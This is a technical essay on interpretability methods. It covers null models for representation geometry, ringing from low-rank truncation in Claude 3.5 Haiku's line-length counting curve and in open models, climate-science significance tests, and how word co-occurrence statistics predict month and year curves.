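If the quantity really is circular, a simpler control is to shift each unit's responses around the circle by its own random amount. *Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (2026) did this with recordings from chickadees, and also used a cruder control that shuffled the positions. The shift keeps each neuron's smoothness and breaks only the relations between neurons, while the shuffle destroys both. Averaged over many shifts, the similarity between responses at each distance also stays the same. Shinn's phantom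 oscillations can arise from shifted copies of a signal, so the shifted data will contain them too.

An analyst needs more than one null model when a result could have several uninteresting explanations. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses and describes the choice of null as one of its most consequential decisions. Its weakest control shuffled the features separately for each gene. Its strictest took the 95th percentile from each null model and compared each result with the highest of these. If all 141 hypotheses were false, testing each one once at the 5% level would still pass about seven.

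### Random subspaces of the same rank

Networks given the same inputs tend to have correlated activations, so a claim that they share a structure also needs a null comparison. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained small transformers from different random initializations on sequences of four symbols. At each step, the current symbol repeats with probability 75%; otherwise, the next symbol in a fixed cycle follows. From each network's 64-dimensional activations, Schiffman extracted a three-dimensional "core" of directions along which the activations vary strongly and which also affect the output.

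Schiffman compared the cores using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the pair of directions, one in each core, whose coordinates correlate most strongly, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and then a third. For three trained networks, the three correlations averaged about 0.98, which suggests that the cores hold the same information.

An appendix repeats the comparison with 12 networks and adds controls of the same rank. Random three-dimensional subspaces had first and second correlations of 0.89 and 0.65, and the cores of untrained networks had 0.90 and 0.79. Only the third correlation clearly separated trained networks from the controls, at 0.95 against 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.45 for untrained networks. The first two correlations are probably high even in the controls because the inputs contain only four symbols. Three principal components hold 89% of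 the activations' variance, so almost any three directions will pick up much of the same signal. The method then finds the mixtures of those directions that agree best and lists the strongest first.

Averaging the three correlations would obscure this difference, since the average is 0.57 for random subspaces and 0.71 for untrained networks. Schiffman also intervened on the networks and found that removing a core reduced accuracy to chance, while removing a random subspace left it unchanged.

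Schiffman also found that the cores of different networks are nearly orthogonal, with an overlap of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random subspaces are a useful comparison for this finding. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an average overlap of 3/64, or 0.047, so the cores are about as orthogonal as we would expect by chance. The networks evidently do not share a coordinate system, but there is no sign that training pushed their cores apart.

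### The harmonics of curve detectors

*Structuring Sparsity* uses a null model to test whether the network or the analysis produces the faster waves in InceptionV1's orientation curve. The curve comes from one block, a group of directions in a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The null model keeps only the slowest wave of the block's input, replaces the rest with equally strong noise that is independent at each of 1,800 orientations, and passes the result through the same block. In the resulting curve, the second and third harmonics, which go around two and three times, each held 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% in the real curve.

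Other evidence suggests that the harmonics come from the network. The block was active at every orientation, so it acted as a linear map, which cannot turn a slow wave into a faster one. The harmonics were also stronger before the block, at 25.9% and 16.8%.

The harmonics exceed the null by factors of 470 and 314, but these factors depend on how finely the researchers sampled orientation. With 1,800 orientations, independent noise spreads evenly over about 900 waves. With 180, it would spread over about 90, so each wave would hold ten times as much of the noise and the factors would fall to about 47 and 31. Noise that is independent at each orientation also isn't smooth, so this null has the same weakness as a shuffle.

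A smooth null would also have most of its variance in slow waves. Individual units in InceptionV1 respond to a narrow range of orientations, and a narrow tuning curve contains many harmonics. Suppose 65% of the variance comes from units with bell-shaped tuning curves (standard deviation 17°) and evenly spread preferred orientations, and the rest comes from broadly tuned units that follow a single cosine.

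| Harmonic | Real curve | Null in *Structuring Sparsity* | Simple tuned units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 65.6% | 58.9% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 0.04% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 0.04% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.04% | 6.4% |

The close match shows that ordinary tuning is enough to produce harmonics of this size. It is not evidence that InceptionV1 has these two kinds of unit, because the 17° and the 65% are fitted to the real curve.

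A comparison that keeps the shape of each unit's tuning curve and only shifts it randomly around the circle would leave nothing to test. A shift does not change the strength of any of the curve's waves, so the shifted units have exactly the same harmonic shares as the original ones. For the raw responses, the shares depend only on the shapes of individual tuning curves, not on how the units' preferred orientations are arranged.

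It would be harder to show that the network treats the second harmonic as a separate signal. *Structuring Sparsity* reports neurons that respond similarly to orientations 180° apart and interprets them as reading that harmonic. Testing this interpretation would require an intervention.

### What climate science has learned

Climate scientists have faced the same problem since at least the 1990s. One of their methods, singular spectrum analysis, applies PCA to overlapping windows of a single time series. Researchers often took a pair of sinusoidal components a quarter of a cycle apart as a sign of a physical oscillation. Early significance tests compared the data with white noise, in which every value is independent of the others.

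Allen and Smith (1996), in *Monte Carlo SSA*, objected that we learn nothing new by rejecting white noise if the system could never have produced it. The climate, for example, stores heat, so warm periods tend to persist even when the weather that drives them is random. They proposed testing against red noise, a random walk with a pull towards its mean. Red noise suits a test for oscillations because its correlations decay exponentially and it has no preferred frequency. A process with a longer memory can itself oscillate, which makes the result hard to interpret. The rising exponential suggested in the recipe for testing periods corresponds to red noise.

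With this test, Allen and Smith found that earlier work had considerably overestimated the evidence for oscillations with periods of years and decades in two historical temperature records. But several oscillations in the Southern Oscillation Index, an air-pressure measure linked to El Niño, remained highly significant.

UCLA's *Monte Carlo SSA*, a guide to the method, describes the procedure. The analyst fits red noise to the series, simulates many series from it, and measures how much each of them varies along the data's own principal directions. The guide gives two warnings that also apply to representations:

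- The null should be the red noise that is hardest to reject, because rejecting an easier version leaves the harder one standing.
- With 40 components and a threshold at the 90th percentile, about four will exceed it by chance.

The comparison is also biased against the simulated series, because PCA chose those directions for how strongly the real data vary along them. Allen and Smith therefore propose a revised test whose false-positive rate is closer to the stated rate.

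*How to detect climate modes* (Dommenget, 2007) applies the same reasoning to maps. Its null model is a diffusive process, in which random disturbances with no spatial pattern spread to neighbouring places. Like the simulated gene maps, this process has broad leading components of its own. Dommenget therefore looks for the patterns that differ most from the null, rather than those with the most variance. *Evaluating EOF modes against a stochastic null hypothesis* (Dommenget, 2007) fits this null to observed components and applies it to sea-surface temperature and air pressure.

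Comparing components by rank can also go wrong, because components with similar variances can change places between samples. In *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, Shields, DeSantis and colleagues examined two pressure patterns in the Southern Hemisphere whose shares of the variance differ by only about one percentage point. The patterns swapped places in 0% to 93% of simulations, depending on the climate model. When two components have variances this close, it is safer to compare the planes they span in the real and null data than to compare individual components by rank.

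## When the model itself has few dimensions to spare

A network can truncate a pattern of similarity before any analyst applies a low-rank approximation. If training packs 150 values into half a dozen dimensions, the network's own vectors can ring, and the bands appear in the full similarity matrix. The best-studied case is how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, represents the number of characters in a line of text.

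### Counting characters in a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often break lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model has to combine the number of characters so far in the line, the maximum width and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these, because it identifies each token only by a number. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the line has to break before it.

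Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability. They then averaged the layer 2 vectors of all tokens at each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance of these 150 means. The curve through the means looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

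A linear regression on the vectors after layer 1 accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count. The representation could still be curved, since a helix also has an axis along which the count rises steadily.

The same curve appears in a sparse dictionary of 10 million features, trained without labels for the character count. Ten of its features are active over overlapping stretches of the line, for example one at 35–55 characters and another at 45–65. Usually two are active at a time, and the stretches get wider at higher counts. Vectors rebuilt from these ten features follow the curve of means closely, with slight kinks at the features' directions.

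Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 probes on the full vectors, one for each count, and their estimates are typically off by about 5 characters. Each probe responds most strongly near its own count. Further away, its response falls and then partly recovers, which produces two faint bands on each side of the diagonal. The cosine similarities among the mean vectors, among the probes' weights and among the feature directions follow a similar pattern, turning negative and then positive again further out.

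These bands are better evidence of compression than the 95%. A staircase of 150 values spans 149 dimensions, yet its first six components already hold 91% of the variance. Averaging raises the share further. If the model's internal estimate for tokens at count 60 scatters around 60 by about 5 characters, averaging those tokens blurs the curve, which removes the fastest waves first. With this blur, the staircase has about 98% of its variance in six components, more than Haiku's curve. But in both versions of the staircase, after centring, the similarity to any given value crosses zero at most once on each side, so it never becomes positive again.

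### The case for ripples

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippled curve is the best compromise between using few dimensions and telling neighbouring counts apart. If each count had its own dimension, all would be easy to distinguish, but one quantity would take up 150 dimensions. If the counts instead lay along a single direction, far enough apart to stand out from the noise, the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale vectors to a standard length before most operations, which bends a straight line into at most half a circle. On a half circle of radius 1, neighbouring counts would be 0.021 apart on average.

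A curve on the sphere can be much longer if it bends through several dimensions. The table compares four ways to place 150 values around a circle, using vectors of length 1.

| Waves used | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours | Similarity of distant values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slowest only | 2 | 0.042 | Falls steadily to −1 |
| The third only | 2 | 0.126 | Returns to 1 at 50 steps |
| The first three, equally strong | 6 | 0.090 | Falls to −0.44, then returns to 0.02 at 53 steps |
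| All, so that every value is orthogonal to the rest | 150 | 1.41 | 0 |

The third wave by itself separates neighbours well, but it assigns identical vectors to values 50 steps apart. Adding the two slower waves almost entirely removes this confusion and keeps most of the extra distance between neighbours. The faster waves cause both the ripples in the curve and the ringing, in which the vectors of distant values become partly alike again.

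Truncation to the leading eigenvectors is optimal in the sense that it gives the closest low-rank match to a chosen pattern of similarity. Gurnee and colleagues chose a pattern in which only neighbours are alike. Their result shows what representation a network would have if it were optimized to match that pattern with a fixed number of dimensions, but it does not show that training optimizes for that match.

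There is some direct evidence that Haiku's own components limit the number of dimensions. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and five of them do most of the counting in layer 0. The output of each lies almost along a single direction, and only their sum curves. Five directions span at most five dimensions, so these heads could not by themselves build a curve that needs many more. (The view of the heads' outputs is itself a projection onto leading components, so they may have smaller parts that it misses.)

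### A hundred points on a sphere

To show that ringing doesn't depend on PCA, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on the unit sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts the six nearest points on either side of it in the sequence and repels all the others. They chose six neighbours to match the typical error of the probes, and they joined the sequence into a loop to avoid effects at the ends. At each time step, the forces move the points, friction slows them, and the program returns them to the sphere.

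The points settle into a rippled curve, and the table of their inner products shows two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions makes the curve bend and ring more. In three dimensions, the curve resembles the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues point out the same shape in Modell and colleagues' plots of colours, dates and the years of the twentieth century.

The ringing comes from packing the points into a small space, since no step of the simulation computes a component or a wave. But the forces keep distant values apart by design, and the program fixes the number of dimensions. The simulation therefore shows that these two conditions are enough to produce ringing, not that they explain Haiku's curve.

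It is reasonable to assume that vectors lie on a sphere for at least one real set of vectors. Gibson (2025) measured the vectors GPT-2 uses for a token's position in the text and found that their lengths vary only moderately past the first 100 positions. Gibson suggests this helps the model cope with rescaling.

Haiku's curve is also close to a sum of waves. With the same number of components, Fourier modes explain at most 10% less of its variance than PCA does. Some shortfall is unsurprising because Fourier modes cannot account for the wider spacing of features at higher counts. But PCA produces wave-like components from almost any smooth ordered data, so the close fit is not specific to counting.

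The ringing gets stronger with depth. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after each of the first four layers and compared their similarities at counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120. With each layer, the central peak narrowed and the rings rose. Their model predicts this, because a narrower peak contains more of the fast waves that a small space leaves out. A drop in noise may also contribute. The five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. More accurate estimates blur the curve less, so ripples that were already there would become easier to see.

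### Comparing a count with a line width

The waves also give the model a way to compare two counts. Each wave has a pair of coordinates, cos(kθ) and sin(kθ), where θ is the angular position on a circle of 150 values and k is the number of times the wave goes around. Moving five steps along the circle adds 12° to θ, so it rotates the pair for k = 1 by 12°, the pair for k = 2 by 24° and the pair for k = 3 by 36°. These rotations are the same for every starting point, so one matrix can move every point five steps along the curve.

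An attention head can apply such a matrix. It computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token, and the inner product of the query and a key determines how much the current token attends to that earlier token. In Haiku, the query carries the current character count, and the key at a previous line break carries the width of that line. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that shift one curve relative to the other, so that the inner product is largest when the count is slightly below the width. This lets the same head detect an approaching line end at any width.

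A single dimension would not allow this. The inner product of two numbers is their product, which keeps growing as either number grows and has no peak where they match. An arbitrary wiggly curve would not work either, because generally no linear map slides it along itself. Gurnee and colleagues note that the curves from their simulation have this shortcoming. A character count also has a first and a last value, so near the ends a linear map can slide its curve only approximately.

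One head is not enough to tell how many characters remain. The example head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Haiku combines several heads with different shifts, and their sum separates values for which any single head would give similar outputs.

The ringing carries over into these inner products, so a count can partly match a width that lies a band away from it. This interference occurs because the vectors for 150 counts cannot all be at right angles in a small space, so some unrelated ones must overlap. It does not mean that the text repeats at that distance. In the earlier table, three waves bring the similarity back up at 53 steps. With only the first two waves, it would come back up at 75 steps for the same text.

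Gurnee and colleagues say the softmax makes the model robust to interference. The softmax turns attention scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose a perfect match scores 10 and a match one band away scores 2. The perfect match gets about 3,000 times as much attention. If all the scores were 70% smaller, the ratio would be only about 11, so the protection depends on the scale of the scores as well as the softmax.

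### The curve in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, but several groups have looked for the same curve in downloadable models. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and averaged the vectors for each count. They measured the angle of each mean in the plane of the first two components, fitted a straight line to the angles, and calculated how many characters a full turn would take. The last row of the table gives the result of the same calculation for a staircase of 150 values.

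| Model | Layer | Variation in count predicted by a linear probe | Variance in three components | Characters per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 79% | 97.1% | 154.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 85% | 95.3% | 154.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 87% | 93.9% | 155.1 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 36% | 78.8% | 177.1 |
| Staircase | – | – | 83% | 184 |

In the three stronger models, the means form a smooth, ordered curve. GPT-2's curve is less regular, and even its largest version predicts only 19.7% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more than size.

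The high shares of variance are again weak evidence that the networks compressed their representations. Llama's probe is typically off by about 20 characters. If that error reflects scatter in the internal estimates, the means of a plain staircase would have over 99% of their variance in three components.

The fitted turn doesn't show that the models count with a period, because a straight-line fit to the staircase's angles has an R² of 0.98, as good as Llama's, and the staircase has no period. The staircase's turn of 184 characters comes from plotting a full wave against half a wave over a range of 150. The stronger models' curves go further around than the staircase's, but their turn is still about as long as the longest line in the data. The T-Tech study also reports that the helix turns clockwise in some models and counterclockwise in others. This difference has no meaning, because flipping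 a component's arbitrary sign reverses the turn.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fitted a helix with one turn per 155 characters to the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The fit had an R² of 0.69 for counts of 20 to 150, but this fell to 0.18 when they extended the range to 300, because the curve did not make a second turn in the three dimensions they used. They had chosen those dimensions using lines of at most 150 characters, so the curve could make a second turn in other dimensions. Even so, the result counts against reading 155 as a period. Both groups relied on PCA and fitted helices, so they reproduce Haiku's curve but not its ringing.

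A related study, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), did compare vectors without PCA. It found three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much remains before a target length. One test used prompts with several random strings of equal length, from 5 to 49 characters. The key at the end of one string encodes its length, and the queries inside the next string encode the current position. For two of the heads, the query and key are most similar where position and length match, as in Haiku.

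Dunefsky and colleagues also describe ringing, in which the centred cosine similarity falls with distance from the diagonal and then rises slightly towards the corners of the matrix. A slight rise is not enough to show truncation, because a long staircase also produces one. There, the centred cosine similarity between the first value and the others falls to about −0.6 three quarters of the way along, then rises to −0.5 at the end. This rise comes from dividing by the vectors' lengths, which are greatest at the ends of the range. A return to positive values, as in Haiku, would be much stronger evidence of truncation.

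Not every ordered quantity produces a rippled curve. Gurnee and colleagues found ringing for the row and column numbers of tables in Haiku, but in the Gemma and Qwen models that Bassi and Tomar examined, one component holds over 90% of the variance among column means at middle and late layers, which leaves little room for ripples. Their tables have only nine columns, and a short range needs less bending to keep neighbours apart. The means for a number's order of magnitude span four or five components but follow no clear order along them, so counting dimensions cannot distinguish this case from a rippled curve.

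The curve also appears in models trained only on this task. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at a fixed width. An ordered curve for the count emerged fairly suddenly, at the same time as the predictions became accurate, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

### Earlier sightings

Researchers had found ripples in learned vectors before the line-breaking study. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each of 1,024 positions in the text and adds it to the token's vector. These position vectors are weights, so an analyst can compare them without averaging over text. Yedidia, in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three components explain about 90% of the position vectors' variance in the smallest GPT-2, and that the points form a helix. The same shape appeared clearly in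 eight of nine versions of the model. Lukas Finnveden had already noticed that the cosine similarities between position vectors rise and fall regularly.

The helices from Stanford's versions of GPT-2 have more loops than those from OpenAI's, although Stanford trained on a public imitation of OpenAI's dataset. If the loops came from a periodic pattern in the text, we would expect both sets of helices to have a similar number of them.

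Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared full position vectors across more models. The similarities oscillate in GPT-2 and in some versions of Meta's OPT and Galactica. The peaks do not line up across models or training sets, so Luo and Love think the peaks are unlikely to reflect the structure of text. They also trained small GPT-2 models on neuroscience articles with the words in normal, reversed or scrambled order. In these models the similarity falls below zero and then returns to zero. Scrambling destroys any rhythm in the word order, so the pattern can arise without one.

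A shortage of dimensions does not fully explain these oscillations either. If it did, similarity should oscillate less in larger models, which have longer vectors. The largest Galactica model fits this prediction, as its similarity declines almost steadily. But GPT-2 oscillates at every size, and the smallest OPT model does not. The number of dimensions a model learns to use for position may matter more than the number available, and it could depend on training details that differ between these models.

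InceptionV1's curve detectors are the corresponding case in image recognition. According to *Curve Detectors*, each of these neurons responds most to curves of one orientation and less as the orientation changes, and together they cover all orientations. Chris Olah predicted that such a family would ripple. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more detectors that fill gaps between the known ones. Gurnee and colleagues credit Gorton with observing the ripples.

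### Finding out who did the truncating

Four measurements help determine whether bands in a plot come from the network or from the analysis. The first matters most, and the others reveal errors that it can miss.

1. **Similarity in the full space.** Split the documents into two halves and compute the mean vector for each value in each half. Compare the means from one half with those from the other, using every dimension. Noise then no longer inflates the diagonal, because the two halves have independent errors. If the centred similarity becomes negative and then positive again, the analyst's projection did not create the bands.

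2. **Similarity of probe weights.** Train a probe for each value on the full vectors, and compare their weights. Bands here support the first result but cannot replace it, because fitting a probe can itself cause ringing. Take 150 values on a circle whose similarity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24 steps and never falls below zero. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, keeps the strong waves almost unchanged and suppresses the weak ones, much like a cut-off. With a penalty of 1% of the largest eigenvalue, a probe's response falls to −0.15 of its peak about 34 steps away and recovers to 0.05 at about 57 steps. Haiku passes this check because its mean vectors ring as well as its probes.

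3. **Effective rank.** One common measure is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It can be calculated directly from a similarity matrix, as the squared sum of the diagonal divided by the sum of all squared entries. For the ten-position circle in the section on truncation, it is 22 for the full vectors and 5 after truncation to five components. If a network had stored the five-component version, the full vectors would therefore give 5. But a low value is not enough on its own. A long staircase has an effective rank of only 2.5, although it spans as many dimensions as it has steps. Outliers also lower the figure, as with the bracket depths that Bassi and Tomar studied, so it is worth recalculating without the first and last values.

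4. **Independent dictionaries.** Look for the quantity in sparse dictionaries of different sizes, or from different groups, that had no access to its labels. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of several sizes divided the character count into similar stretches, and that their feature directions rang too. The T-Tech study used public dictionaries for Llama and Gemma and found features that peak at particular counts, such as 62 and 69. This agreement makes it unlikely that the curve comes from sorting tokens by count before averaging. It does not make the features basic units of the model, because all the dictionaries favour sparse descriptions and might cut up a smooth curve in similar ways. In Haiku, three features cover roughly the same 20–45 characters and differ mainly in how they respond to the width of the line.

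## Predicting the curve from the statistics of the data

A loop or ripple in the full vectors is a real feature of the network's representations, but it may come from word statistics in the training text. For example, "January" appears near "February" more often than near "July". If such counts alone can predict the curve, the curve is not evidence that the network encodes anything about the calendar beyond which words appear together.

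### From word counts to coordinates

Word embedding models such as word2vec learn from such counts alone. Karkada and colleagues start from a table that compares the frequency of each pair of words with chance. If P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities, the entry for the pair is

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))).

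A pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts gets 0. A pair that occurs together twice as often as chance predicts gets 0.67, close to the natural logarithm of 2, and a pair that never occurs together gets −2.

Training a word2vec-style model approximately gives each word its coordinates on the leading eigenvectors of this table, with each eigenvector scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value. This is the truncated eigendecomposition from the first section, except that training performs the truncation. If the table has no negative eigenvalues and the vectors have enough dimensions, the inner product of two words' vectors equals their entry in the table. The centred 12-by-12 block for the months then determines their PCA plot.

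Karkada and colleagues add one assumption, which they call translation symmetry, that a pair's entry depends only on how far apart the two words are in time or space. December and January should therefore have the same entry as June and July. In English Wikipedia (2.7 billion words after cleaning), the assumption fits pairs of months and pairs of years well, except when a word is paired with itself. That exception adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* repeats the count for months on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia and finds that the average entry at each distance accounts for 87% of the variation among individual pairs.

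To run the check on a network's own vectors:

1. Count how often each pair of words occurs within a window of, say, 16 words, and convert the counts to the table M.
2. Average the entries over all pairs the same distance apart, and see how much of the variation the averages explain. If they explain little, the symmetry fails and the waves need not appear.
3. Centre the averaged table and find its leading eigenvectors. Scale each by the square root of its eigenvalue to get the predicted coordinates.
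4. Overlay the network's PCA coordinates, allowing one overall change of scale, reflections, and rotations only among components with equal variance.

### One kernel on a circle and on a line

Under this assumption the months give sine and cosine components, as any points on a circle do. The exponential kernel also fixes their sizes. As before, σ is the distance over which similarity falls by a factor of e, on a circle of circumference 2 or a line of length 2. For many evenly spaced values, the amplitude of component n is

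a(n) = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k(n)²)),

where k(n) is the frequency of the wave in radians per unit of length. The square of the amplitude is proportional to the component's variance.

The formula is the same for months and years, but the possible frequencies differ. On a circle, k can only be π, 2π, 3π and so on. Karkada and colleagues show that on a line, the ends instead restrict k to solutions of tan k = −σk for the sines and tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines.

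If σ = 0.5, similarity falls by a factor of e over three months of the year, or over 80 of the 320 years from 1700 to 2020. For the slowest wave on the circle, σ²k² is 0.25 × 9.87 = 2.47, and the amplitude is √(1/3.47) = 0.54.

| Component | Circle: cycles | Circle: amplitude | Line: cycles | Line: amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.62 | 0.37 |
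| 4 | 2 | 0.30 | 2.06 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.21 | 2.58 | 0.24 |

On the circle, the first two components form the closed loop, and the third adds the ripple, with an amplitude 0.56 times that of the first. This ratio is between one half and one for every σ, so an exponential kernel always produces a noticeable ripple. A much flatter ripple in a ring of months would mean that similarity falls off more gently between close neighbours than it does with an exponential kernel.

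The line also gives sinusoids, although history has no cycle. Plotting any two of them against each other gives a Lissajous curve, and the first two form an open loop. In the example, component 1 peaks 84% of the way along the range and falls to three quarters of its peak value by the end, so the ends of the curve bend towards each other.

With a narrower kernel, the ends are even closer together. If σ is 0.1, or 16 years out of 320, the gap between the first and last years is only 28% of the loop's width. A reader could take this for a nearly closed ring, although the vectors for 1700 and 2020 are as different as those of any two distant years. A closed loop in a two-component plot is therefore evidence of a cycle only if the first and last items are also similar in the full space.

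### How well the predictions hold

The predicted curves match the word embeddings closely, but this is a fairly easy test. Karkada and colleagues computed those embeddings from the eigenvectors of M rather than by training a model, so the match tests only the symmetry and the choice of kernel. Gemma 2 2B is a harder test because it is a transformer trained to predict text. Its representations of months also form a closed loop, and its representations of years form an open curve with ripples.

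The theory predicts the relative sizes of the components better than their overall scale. The real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, while the simple version of the theory assumes there are no negative ones.

The prediction also extends to finer and less regular sets of words. When Karkada and colleagues treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 vectors traced the predicted Lissajous curves. The 48 contiguous US states do not lie on a grid, so no formula gives their components. Components computed from a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between states still showed broad patterns like those in word embeddings and in Gemma.

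The word "May" is an exception because it is also a verb, which distorts its position in the word embeddings. In Gemma, it also sits off the circle when the prompt is only the month's name. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer, which pair counts that ignore context could not have predicted.

Most of these comparisons are visual, but *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* reports an average cosine of 0.96 between the predicted and actual positions of the months in the first four components, against 0.35 after shuffling the labels. The difference shows only that calendar order matters. The angles between successive months are more informative. Their medians are 31° in the slow plane and 66° in the next, compared with the 30° and 60° that exact symmetry would give.

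The same paper applies the method to music, where the cycle is less obvious. The frequency with which two of the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other in Bach's 371 chorales depends mostly on their musical relation, not on the key. Averaging over that symmetry keeps 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence table. The resulting prediction, which includes the "circle of fifths" from music theory, matches the chord embeddings with a cosine of 0.98. Four old astronomy books with 131,000 tokens in total were enough to place stars and other celestial objects roughly on a sphere, with a cosine of 0.55. That is within the range the theory predicts for such a small sample.

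Nonlinear networks need not follow the eigenvectors when they have spare dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data whose correlations followed a circle, a figure of eight or a sphere. With two or three dimensions, linear and nonlinear autoencoders learned similar patterns of similarity. With more dimensions, such as eight, the nonlinear autoencoders switched to sparser patterns. A prediction can therefore fail because the network is nonlinear or because there is something special about the concept.

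### Reading the year from the waves

A linear probe can recover a date from these waves because the date is also a sum of waves. On the circle, a coordinate that rises from −1 to 1 and then jumps back is a sum of sines with amplitudes in the ratio 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. A probe using only the slowest pair of components explains 61% of the coordinate's variance, and one using the five slowest pairs explains 89%. The unexplained share shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components.

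Karkada and colleagues tested this on word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, training a probe on 60 random years and testing it on 60 others. At first the error fell at about the predicted rate as components were added. Once the probe had as many components as training years, it fitted those years perfectly and its error on the others rose sharply. An unregularised probe with that many components can fit any labels, so only its error on held-out years is informative.

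Accurate decoding thus requires no representation of time beyond word associations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes the same argument about places. In fixed word vectors, the similarity between a place's name and a single common word correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the common words used is a coordinate.

### Why the month circle survives without month pairs

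The months still form a circle in the right order after the data on how often they appear together is removed. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of the Wikipedia table to zero, the value expected by chance, and recomputed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The similarities between the months in the new embeddings closely matched the erased entries.

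The paper's abstract describes this experiment as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. Deleting those sentences would also have removed some of the months' pairings with other words, so the experiment removed somewhat less data than the abstract suggests.

Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". They model the time of year as a hidden variable that raises the probability of each seasonal word around its date. In this model, two words with nearby dates occur together more often than they would by chance, even if neither is a month.

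Suppose there are 1,200 seasonal words, including the 12 months, spread evenly over the year, and the similarity between them follows a single cosine. April's coordinate on the once-a-year wave is a weighted sum of its entries with all 1,200 words. Erasing its entries with the months changes that sum by 1%. In general, the eigenvalue of a seasonal wave grows with the number of seasonal words, while the erased block stays the same size.

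This recovery of real structure missing from the table depends on the low-rank approximation. In the simplest version of the theory, vectors with all 25,000 dimensions would reproduce the zeros exactly, and the circle would disappear. Limiting the vectors to 1,000 dimensions keeps the large seasonal components and drops many of the small ones needed to reproduce the zeros.

Karkada and colleagues checked the explanation by building embeddings from the 12 months and just ten seasonal words, again without month pairs. The months returned to their circular order. They did not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors follow the months around the year, so these words were expected to carry seasonal information. The experiment showed that ten of them are enough to restore the circular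 order.

### What the loop and the ripples say about the model

A closed loop in the full vectors reflects a real cycle in the data, because text about December is often also about January. The ripples are higher harmonics of the same yearly pattern, not evidence of a second, faster cycle. The text statistics are enough to produce the ripples, though they may also help a network with few dimensions to spare.

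The loop and the ripples don't show that a model computes with the shape, since word embeddings have both and perform no computation. The evidence from language models is mixed. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* moved a day or month to another position on its circle in the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the models' calendar answers shifted accordingly. The models therefore use the circle to identify the starting day or month. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around a circle of twelve.

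The check is also limited to quantities that appear as words in the text. Character counts do not, so word co-occurrence cannot explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve for them.

### Does distance along the curve mean anything?

Modell and colleagues relate distance along such curves to distance between a concept's values. They assume that for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which for small d is about −2g′(0)·d². A short step along the curve therefore has length of about √(−2g′(0))·d. Adding up these steps shows that the length of a path along the curve is proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the concept's values, even where the curve bends.

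They tested this by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route between vectors through the links. For the dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, route length and calendar distance had a correlation of 0.97.

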